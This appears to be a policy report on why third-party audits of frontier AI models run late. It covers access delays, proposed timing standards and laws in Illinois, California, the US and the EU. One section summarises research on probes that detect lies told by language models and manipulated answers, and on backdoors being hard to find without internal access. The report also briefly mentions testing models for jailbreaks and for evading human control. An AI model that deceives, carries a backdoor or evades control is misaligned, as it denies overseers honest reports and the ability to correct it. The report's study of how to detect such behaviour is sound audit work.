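Selective disclosure can reverse a comparison, making the developer that published everything look the worst. In the example, suppose the other developers had two more audits whose waits they never published, both longer than 31 days. Comparing how all the waits rank from shortest to longest would then give a p-value of 39%, which is no evidence against A. Before trusting a split, an investigator should count the missing audits and repeat the calculation with the least favourable waits those audits could plausibly have had.

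Public data are too sparse for even the smallest useful test. The list by miclchen gives METR's access times for five OpenAI launches but only one Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR mostly tested in a single week. A test comparing one audit with five can't produce a p-value below 1/6. The week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wasn't the shortest of the six access periods, since METR had six days with o1-preview.

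Outsiders can compare slightly more among Anthropic's auditors. For Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days, CAISI had a one-week window, and Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days before launch. Anthropic may have favoured some auditors, or the auditors may have been free at different times. These figures show how long the auditors had the model, not how long they waited for it, and no public source gives the dates on which all three asked for access.

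### The cost of a wrong accusation

In the invented example, a newspaper that accused the developer of deliberate delay whenever it had all three pieces of evidence would be wrong in 144 of 432 cases, or one in three. Developers that saw a competitor wrongly accused over its published dates might stop publishing theirs. An auditor whose statement led to the story might lose access to the next model. Auditors can be wrongly accused too, and a small nonprofit may find it harder than a large company to recover its reputation.

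A journalist can publish what the evidence establishes, for example that the auditor had a team ready on 3 March, received the model on 31 March and had to report by 7 April. Publishing nothing would leave 288 deliberate delays unexamined. Readers can judge the dates without any claim about motive, and the developer can correct a wrong date more easily than it can disprove an accusation.

More serious actions should also require stronger evidence. A suspicious date is enough to justify a question, and an auditor's statement that it was kept waiting may justify calling witnesses. Accusing someone of hiding a danger requires evidence that they knew about it and delayed the audit for that reason.

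### Questions to put to both parties

The developer and the auditor should each answer the same questions before seeing the other's replies. Questions about dates should come first because documents can confirm the answers. Questions about motive are more useful once both sides have committed to a timeline.

1. Will the developer release the auditor from its confidentiality terms so that it can discuss dates and access, even if the findings stay secret?
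2. When did the auditor first ask for access, and which version of the model did it ask for?
3. What dates did the two sides agree for access, findings and publication? Who asked for any changes, and when?
4. When did the auditor have a suitable team free, and what else was that team working on?
5. When did usable access begin? Did faults, usage caps or a change of model interrupt it?
6. During each gap of more than three working days, who had to act next, and what did the other side do in the meantime?
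7. What would have shortened the wait? Did anyone ask for it, and who refused?
8. How long did the developer's other auditors and the auditor's other clients wait during the same period?
9. When did the developer set the release date, and did it move the date after the auditor's request or after any early results?
10. When did the developer first see a draft? What did it ask the auditor to remove, and did any of the changes affect a conclusion?
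11. What had the developer's own tests shown about the same risk when the auditor asked for access, and when did it tell the auditor?
12. Which emails, access logs or draft contracts support these answers, and who outside both organisations may inspect them?

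## What standards for timely audits have been proposed?

Outsiders have to reconstruct the dates of an audit because developers and auditors don't record them in a standard way. Researchers and auditors have proposed rules that would make late audits rarer or easier to explain, but only some of these rules specify a number of days.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Audits at higher levels take longer because the auditor checks more of the developer's claims instead of trusting them. The costs in the table are the group's rough estimates.

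| Level | Length | Cost | What the auditor can examine | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with limited internal information | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | One or more systems, internal safety documents and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
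| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

The group recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra were too short even for AAL-1. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-1, and Apollo Research's four months would be long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also requires interviews with staff from several departments, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to.

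The levels could work as a remedy for delay, though Brundage and colleagues don't present them as one. If a developer held up an AAL-2 audit until only three weeks remained, the auditor could issue an AAL-1 report instead. Customers would see the lower level even if they didn't know about the delay.

The group wants auditors to have "adequate time" for an audit, prompt answers to their questions and rapid access to updated material, but it doesn't say how many days any of these should take. Several of its members work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain business if developers adopted the levels.

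### What happens when a developer refuses access

Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to agree beforehand how to escalate disputes about what an audit needs, and they want an independent mediator so that these disputes don't delay the audit. They call for a rapid process but set no time limit. Transluce's published terms let it appeal within OpenAI but don't provide for an outside mediator.

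The developer and the auditor could also agree to pause the clock on the access window while a dispute is open, much as the FDA does while it waits for a company to respond. This is an inference from the FDA's practice, and it would protect the auditor's time only if the developer had to hold back the model during the pause.

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without adequate justification. For example, a developer might claim that its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon even without its filters, but refuse to let the auditor test an unfiltered version. The auditor would then assume the unfiltered model may be dangerous and judge the filters on that basis.

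The group lists this rule among its safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, which nobody can yet provide, and mentions only refusals. Extending the rule to delay seems fair when a delay has the same effect as a refusal, as when a developer offers auditors the unfiltered model the day after launch without a good reason.

Two financial auditing standards, the international ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105, are milder than Brundage and colleagues suggest when they cite them in describing adverse inference as established practice. Under ISA 705, an auditor whose client withholds evidence asks management to lift the restriction, then tells the client's board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap could matter in only one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts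 as a whole, the auditor either withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion, which means declining to say whether the accounts are right. Under AS 3105, too, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes significant restrictions.

An auditor gives an adverse opinion, which says that the accounts are wrong, only after finding evidence that they are. If evidence is missing, the auditor therefore reports being unable to tell, rather than assuming the worst. ISA 705 comes closest to adverse inference where it says that a restriction imposed by management may affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. It also says that evidence can be missing because of timing, for instance when a company appoints its auditor too late to watch the annual stock count.

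A disclaimer has consequences in finance because listed companies need an auditor's opinion, and the SEC generally doesn't accept a disclaimer in its place. An AI developer can usually release its model whatever the auditor writes. That may be a reason for a stronger rule for AI, but neither of the two standards Brundage and colleagues cite provides one.

The main objection to adverse inference is that it could punish developers for honest mistakes. UK AISI received a misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5, and inferring from this that the model's safeguards had failed would have treated what may have been a technical fault as evidence of danger. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by limiting the rule to unjustified refusals and allowing arbitration. But arbitration takes time, and a developer can present almost any refusal as a security precaution.

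The financial approach suggests a fairer first step, in which the auditor would call the claim unverified, name the missing evidence and say who could supply it. The auditor would draw an adverse inference only if the developer missed an agreed deadline for supplying the evidence and gave no good reason. In OpenAI's case, the failed check in April would have counted only as missing evidence, and OpenAI could have removed the doubt by sending a working copy in May.

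### More auditors

Faster access won't help if no auditor is available to use it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and specialist ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A lead auditor could then assemble a team from several organisations. People without accreditation could still gain experience by doing limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills.

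At the group's estimated prices, the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months would pay for roughly 120 to 240 AAL-1 audits. METR couldn't carry out that many with a few dozen staff, so training may do more than donations to shorten the wait for established auditors.

Fear of lawsuits could also reduce the supply of auditors. Auditors usually have far less money than the developers they examine, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may decline to audit the riskiest systems. The most dangerous models could then go without an audit, which outsiders might easily mistake for concealment. The group proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but wants it to be narrow so that victims of a harmful model can still hold somebody responsible.

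It also recommends that independent watchdogs measure total audit capacity and how fast it is growing, and that someone report on the state of the field at least quarterly. These reports would help outsiders check a claim that no auditor was free, especially if they included separate figures for each specialty.

### How many days are enough?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, of which the first two require at least 20 business days and the third more than 20. The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and matches the advice in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

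In their view, auditors with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing tests and try common jailbreaks, but usually can't design new tests, build the tools a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat tests that failed. METR had this problem with OpenAI's first o1 models.

Charnock and colleagues don't test how much more auditors find in 20 days than in ten, and they apply the 20-day figure inconsistently. They write that auditors at the first level have "minimal time", too little to repeat tests or design new ones. Yet that level guarantees 20 business days, which they elsewhere treat as enough for both. The 20-day figure is better understood as a reasonable convention than as a measured threshold.

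A minimum also needs a rule for when the testing window ends. Private testers first had access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 17 weekdays before the limited release and 26 before the wide one. OpenAI would therefore have met a 20-weekday minimum only if the window ended at the wide release. If the minimum is meant to find dangers before anyone can misuse the model, the limited release is the better end point, though OpenAI chose the companies that got access at that stage.

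Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer windows may delay releases and take up the time of developers' staff, and that the model may change so much in 20 days that the auditor's version no longer resembles the released one. They also assume that an auditor's staffing stays the same however long the audit lasts, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A busy auditor would have to take those hours from other clients. If the hypothetical three-team auditor received one request every two weeks and each audit took two weeks on average, the average wait would be less than a day. If audits took four weeks on average, the wait would rise to 1.8 weeks. A minimum window might therefore make audits less rushed but also delay them, unless the number of auditors grew too.

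A fixed period can also encourage rushed work. An auditor may stop on day 20 because the contract specifies 20 days, and a developer may treat the minimum as a maximum. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar problem in audit standards generally, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that people judged by a measure start working to improve the measure instead of what it is meant to track. An agreement could reduce this risk by specifying the audit's tests as well as its length. If the auditor had finished only six of ten tests by day 20, it would have to ask for more time or report the other four as unfinished.

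A single time limit is unlikely to suit every kind of audit. A specific test, as OpenAI's playbook defines it, needs far less time than the company-wide assessments that METR prefers. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the schedule to how fast things change. They would review a company's management once or twice a year, add reviews after events such as releases and serious incidents, and constantly monitor deployed systems' behavior with automated tools. An assessment that isn't tied to a launch is less likely to be rushed, but it needs its own due date so that people can tell whether it is late.

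### Recording how the time was used

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for describing how an audit was carried out. The checklist covers how long the full evaluation took, whether that was enough for comprehensive testing, how many auditors worked on it, and whether they could complete everything they had planned. It sets no minimum period. The answers could appear on a separate card or in the audit report.

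The study covered 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and only seven listed the auditors' resources, such as time, computing power and access to the model. Of the 21 company policies and government rules it covered, only two required or recommended that auditors report this information.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked with AI evaluations and used eight of the interviews. Four of the eight supported setting time frames in advance. One, who developed evaluations at an AI company, said that time and other resources were hard to measure in a chaotic situation. That makes it harder to reconstruct the dates afterwards, which is a good reason to record each request and reply on the day it happens.

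An audit card would show that an audit was short but not who shortened it. The checklist has no entry for when the auditor requested access, when it had a team free, or how long each side took to reply. METR could truthfully have put "two weeks" on a card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without telling readers about the late bug notice in its log. Adding a log to the card would combine this proposal with a split clock.

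Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a card takes time from auditors who may have little to spare, and that readers may be unable to check the answers. A log that both sides sign would help with checking, because each side could challenge the other's dates. It could also save time later if it settled an argument about who was late.

Developers may object that the dates reveal secrets, since a competitor that sees when an auditor received each version of a model could guess when the developer finished training and how often it revised the model. For a released model, the developer and auditor could publish the log after launch, when the dates are less useful to competitors. For a model the developer never releases, they could give the log to a regulator or another trusted outsider. Brundage and colleagues accept that details of an audit's scope often have to stay private, but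 think readers need to know who carried out the audit, when, why and how.

### What each remedy would reveal or prevent

The table compares seven remedies and separates what researchers have proposed from inferences based on their proposals or on practice in other industries.

| Remedy | What it would reveal or prevent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum access window | Prevents a few days of testing from passing as a full audit | Proposed by Charnock and colleagues and in AEF-1 |
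| Dated access log | Reveals who was waiting for whom | Staufer and colleagues propose reporting the time taken; assigning each gap to one side is an inference from the split clock |
| Stated reason for delay | Gives outsiders a claim to check against later evidence | Brundage and colleagues want reports to explain exclusions, including denied access; a notice of lateness is an inference from the SEC's Form 12b-25 |
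| Publication date fixed in advance | Prevents either side from waiting for a convenient moment | Inference; the audit card only asks when results will appear |
| Reserved auditor time | Reveals whether a team was free | Inference |
| Testing during training | Prevents a late final version from using up all the testing time | Charnock and colleagues propose access to earlier versions; Brundage and colleagues propose reviews of training runs |
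| Public note that an audit is incomplete | Prevents silence at launch from passing as a good result | Brundage and colleagues want limitations in the report; a note before the report is an inference from Barnes's remarks on missed evaluations |

Reserving auditors' time in advance and keeping a dated log would do the most to distinguish a shortage of auditors from a delay by the developer. If an auditor reserves a team for the 20 business days from 1 March 2027 and the developer doesn't provide the model until 15 March, the auditor loses ten of those days. A shortage of auditors can't be the reason, though a shortage of engineers at the developer could be.

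Reserving a team is expensive if the model comes late. If a 20-day audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, ten idle days cost $150,000 to $300,000. The contract could make the developer pay for the idle days, though a company earning millions of dollars a week might hardly notice. The delays could harm other clients more, because they can create a real shortage of auditors. If models routinely arrived two weeks late, each four-week audit would occupy a team for six weeks. The three-team auditor with a request every two weeks would then have no spare capacity, and its queue would grow without limit.

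Testing during training would let an auditor build and debug its tools on an early version of the model and spend the final days checking what had changed. This works less well for safeguards, because an auditor can't verify them before they exist. Developers usually assess risk in two stages, first a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to control them (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). A single 20-day window could therefore leave plenty of time to test capabilities but almost none to test safeguards, as may have happened with GPT-5.5. Separate windows for the two stages would prevent this, though neither Charnock and colleagues nor Brundage and colleagues propose them.

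A fixed publication date could pressure an auditor that has just found something alarming and needs to check it. On that date, the auditor could publish a short note instead of the full report, listing which tests it had finished, which remained, and whose action it was waiting for. The note wouldn't have to include any results. But if auditors published these notes only when they had bad news, the notes would reveal that the news was bad, so auditors would have to publish one for every unfinished audit.

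### Can more data or computing power replace access?

The question an auditor is trying to answer determines whether it should accept more queries or computing power instead of access to the model's internals, or keep waiting for that access.

Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's number of queries, its size (their measure of computing power), and its level of access to the model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. At higher levels, it received a measure of how strongly the model favoured that answer, and then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

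In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The second task was to detect manipulation, the swapping of answers between questions. Each of these tasks used about 1,500 or more small classifiers. The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

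For the last two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More queries | More computing power | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
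| Manipulation | No help when the probe saw only the answers; otherwise little gain beyond about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped, except for the smallest probes | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 | Added 0.13 with the first hidden layer and 0.01 or less with each further one |

An auditor measuring fairness could start work immediately by running more queries instead of waiting for access to the model's hidden layers. The fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor can find most of it with a large enough sample. If the auditor waited a month for that access anyway, much of the delay would be its own choice.

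An auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot detect manipulation, and even a million extra queries would not make up for the lack of internal access. The developer has substituted a real answer from the same model, so nothing about the answer itself looks wrong. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer still carried information about which question the model had received.

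Lie detection falls in between. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, close to their 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they averaged 0.98. Since the first layer provided nearly all the benefit, a developer worried about trade secrets might offer access to that layer alone, which could shorten the negotiation. Mistral's model was the exception, because deeper layers kept improving the results and more data could make up for missing access.

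The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind of lie. More data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor that waited for every resource it requested could still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

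These results don't settle what a real auditor needs, because Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on examples with known answers, which an auditor often lacks, and a person can change tactics during an audit in ways a probe can't. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about trading one resource for another. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for limited time, because an auditor that sees the probability of each answer doesn't have to estimate it by asking the same question many times. But they think some flaws, such as hidden backdoors, are very hard to find without internal access, however much the auditor knows about the training data. The manipulation results support their view that internal access is needed, but the fairness results show that it matters much less for some audits.

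Goyal and colleagues mention audit length as another resource that researchers could vary, but they didn't test it. Collecting more data to make up for less access can take time. If a usage cap limited an auditor to 150 transcripts a day, collecting 3,000 would take 20 days, while collecting 100 would take less than one. A developer that offers more queries in place of internal access should therefore raise the cap or lengthen the access window.

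## What do laws and government agreements require about audit timing?

A law can protect auditors' time at every developer, including those that would not agree to do so in a contract. Few laws on advanced AI require an audit, and most of those that do were not written to address late audits. The table uses six questions to compare the three sets of rules that go furthest. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

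| Question | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, with extra assessments for very large ones | Companies that signed the code, for their most capable models |
| By when? | They must hire an auditor every year from 2028, with no date for finishing | Within a year of enactment they must hire an auditor; very large developers need a report at least every six months | In time for the safety report due when the model goes on the market |
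| How soon must the auditor get access? | No time limit | "Timely" | The European Commission sets a date when it evaluates a model itself |
| What if no auditor is free? | No exception | The extra assessments start only after a licensed assessor has capacity | The developer can go without one after an early search |
| Does anyone record the reasons for delay? | Only if the delay breaks another rule | The assessor reports limits on access | The developer explains a missing evaluation to the EU's AI Office |
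| What is the highest penalty? | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Illinois sets a date for hiring the auditor

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires each developer it covers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as having "no analog in California or New York law".

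The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's other rules, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks (the law calls it a framework). The audit does not test a particular model, and the developer can release models without waiting for it to finish.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and still have no report a year later. The attorney general could argue that an endless audit doesn't count, because the penalties cover a failure to have an auditor "perform" one, but without a deadline it would be unclear when a slow audit became illegal.

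The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the law sets no deadline for providing them. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. These precautions would slow an audit even if the developer acted in good faith, and a developer that wanted delay could use them as an excuse.

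The law does more to prevent delay at the publication stage. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. But the law doesn't mention drafts, so a developer that spent three months commenting on a draft could claim that it hadn't yet received the report and the 30 days hadn't begun.

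The auditor must also explain any material departure from the section of the law that contains these rules. That section also gives the auditor a right of access, so a refusal to hand over documents arguably belongs in the report. A four-week wait for the same documents is harder to classify because the law sets no deadline for the developer to provide them.

Outsiders would gain some evidence. When a large developer releases a model, it must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it need not give dates. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents are legally protected if they report violations to the attorney general. But a dated list of requests would probably be in the auditor's working papers, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law if officials obtain them.

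The penalties are small for companies of this size. The developer in the earlier example gained $4 million for each week a bad report was late, so it would earn back a first fine of $1 million in less than two days.

### California and New York regulate auditors or disclosure

DLA Piper (2026) finds the Illinois law very similar in scope and substance to California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act, apart from the Illinois audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a law under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Developers in New York therefore have disclosure deadlines to meet but no audit deadline.

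California's governor approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for official designation as an "independent verification organization". Developers are explicitly not required to use these organisations. But the law gives them a reason to want a finished audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit carried out to a recognised standard.

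The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors can carry out audits that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), audit reports must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Readers would therefore learn if the auditor never received an unfiltered model, but not necessarily if the model arrived three weeks late.

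AB 1405 could also cause delays. An auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter being audited, which rules out some of the few people who know the systems. The agency also has no deadline for processing applications, so a qualified auditor might still be waiting for a decision in January 2029. The law addresses part of this risk by providing that it shall not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits that earlier laws already require.

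Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Six members of Congress from both parties introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it in two House committees.

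The bill would require a large developer to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. The verifier is an outside body that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the timing of the second duty depend on the supply of auditors. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year from the day the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and officials licensed the first such verifier on 1 October 2027, the developers would have until 1 October 2028.

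This is better than guessing years ahead when enough auditors will exist, but licensing a single verifier would start the countdown for every company, even if that verifier could take only one client. If five companies had to hire by October 2028 and the country's verifiers could serve only two, the bill would make no exception for the other three. The countdown also depends on how quickly a government official issues the first licence. A slow official would postpone the duty for everyone, and a shortage of verifiers would look much the same as a shortage of staff to read their applications.

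Once an assessment is under way, the bill leaves much less room for delay than Illinois law does. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't keep a finished report from officials. The developer has 14 days to respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to judge the response. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving the original.

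The developer must also give the verifier "timely access upon request", and each day of a violation counts as a separate violation. Four weeks of unlawful delay could cost up to $28 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A court would have to decide what "timely" means unless officials defined it in regulations. In its report, the verifier must describe any material limit on its access, which would make it harder for a developer to block an audit quietly.

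Under the bill, verifiers that fail in their duties could lose their licences. That would deter an auditor from withholding an awkward finding, but it could also remove an honest auditor that had taken on too much work, leaving its clients to join other queues. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

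The bill could also end the Illinois audits because, according to BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, praises its "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. If the bill passed late in 2027, developers might stop preparing for a state audit due within weeks and wait a year for the federal one.

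It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Developers had no such conditions when the government held up releases in June 2026.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers outside auditors as well as internal controls. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that delayed an audit it had promised under the accord would risk its reputation but not a fine.

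### The European Union lets developers plead a shortage

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

Under the code, qualified outside evaluators test a developer's model unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer can't find an evaluator. To rely on the second exception, the developer must have started looking early. The code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This is a milder response to missing evidence than adverse inference.

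Of the rules here, this one is the most useful for telling a real shortage of auditors from an excuse. A developer that says every auditor was busy has to show that it asked them, and auditors who saw the call can contradict its claim.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks, but this is also only an example. When a developer releases a model, it sends a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If no outsider tested the model, the report has to justify the lack of outside testing. Otherwise, it describes the access and resources the outside testers received. The public may see none of this, because developers need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to manage the risks.

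Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and each request for access must include a deadline. But it can evaluate a model only when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a large-scale risk, so these evaluations do not replace routine audits.

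The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for refusing access, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. It would therefore have to investigate whether a capacity limit, neglect or a deliberate choice caused the delay, a question the Illinois attorney general could largely ignore.

### Is a shortage of auditors a good reason to wait?

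California might have required audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, included an audit requirement that would have started years after the rest of the law to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law that September (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

The argument for waiting had some merit. METR was still struggling to hire a year after the law passed. If a law requires more audits than auditors can carry out, officials must punish companies for a shortage they can't control, leave the law unenforced, or accept careless audits. The EU had to postpone its medical device deadlines partly because it had too few assessors.

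The quality of auditors is a concern as well as their number. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors. She was objecting to a registry, but her argument applies even more strongly to compulsory audits, since a company forced to hire an auditor may hire a bad one. The chamber represents businesses that would bear the costs, but auditors also agree that their standards are unfinished.

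The opposing argument is that auditors won't appear until they have customers. An investor has little reason to pay for training 20 auditors if developers can cancel their audits whenever a launch is close. If audits are required by law, the investor knows when the work will start and that it will recur every year. Fathom, which campaigns for private auditing, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

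A mandate might create less capacity than its supporters hope, because few companies would have to buy audits. Suppose ten developers each paid $300,000 to $600,000 a year, the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit. The total of $3 million to $6 million would pay for only six to twelve researchers at METR's top salary. The continuing assessments in the federal bill would bring in more money.

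METR's hiring problems may also be weak evidence of a shortage of auditors for the Illinois audits. Testing whether a model can evade human control takes rare skills, while checking whether a company followed its own published plan is closer to what accountants and lawyers already do. Illinois lets an auditor hire technical experts on contract, so an accounting firm could enter the market without recruiting a whole research team. But an accountant who learns to check safety plans still can't test a model, so training more of them wouldn't increase the number of people who can.

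Even if the shortage was real, it justified postponing the duty rather than dropping it. A fixed date several years ahead would have given auditors a market to prepare for, and dropping the duty removed that market. Illinois took a middle course, allowing almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first date for hiring an auditor. It is not yet clear whether that is long enough.

Legislators can also relieve a shortage by spreading audits out. If ten developers apply on the same day to an auditor with three teams, and each audit takes eight weeks, the developers wait 9.6 weeks on average and the last audit ends in week 32. If one developer applies every three weeks instead, nobody waits and the last audit ends in week 35. Illinois lets developers choose when in the year to hire an auditor, so audits could be spread out but may still cluster.

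### One late audit under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer covered by both sets of rules plans to release a model on 1 March 2028. It hires one auditor to test the model before release and to do its yearly Illinois audit.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | The auditor asks for the model |
| 14 February | The developer provides it |
| 1 March | The developer releases the model after 12 weekdays of testing |
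| 31 March | The auditor sends the developer a draft of its Illinois report |
| 30 June | After three months of comments, the auditor sends the final report |
| 30 July | The developer publishes a redacted copy |

Under the Illinois law, the public is more likely to learn why testing was short if the developer had made precise commitments. If its published framework guaranteed outside testers 20 business days, the auditor would have to report the shortfall and explain it. If the framework said only that the company "works with external experts", giving testers 12 days would break no promise, and the report could leave out the 28-day wait.

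The AI Office would probably notice the short test sooner. The safety report it received at release would describe the evaluator's access and resources, and 12 weekdays is well below the 20 business days the code suggests. The report doesn't have to include the date of the auditor's request, so the office would still have to ask what happened between 17 January and 14 February.

If the developer said that its only access engineer was busy, the office could use its legal powers to demand the emails and fine the company for a misleading answer. An email from a manager telling the engineer to hold back a finished model would be strong evidence of deliberate delay. If the emails instead showed that the company had refused the engineer's request for a second engineer, the office would have to decide whether the company had been negligent, which is harder. But the office might never publish what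 it found.

Illinois is more likely to expose the delay after the release. If the March draft counts as the auditor's report, the developer should have published it by 30 April and was three months late. If only the June version counts, the developer published on the last permitted day. The attorney general could compare the two versions to see whether the developer spent those months correcting errors or arguing over an unwelcome conclusion. The EU rules don't govern when a developer publishes an Illinois audit.

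The two systems differ most if the developer never finds an auditor. In Illinois, the developer would break the law even if every auditor in the country were fully booked, though a court could take that into account when setting the fine. In the EU, the developer could open a public call on 10 January, close it on 4 February and release the model in March without an outside test. The AI Office would need to read the terms of that call, because an offer of four days' access to a filtered model might attract nobody even if several auditors were free.
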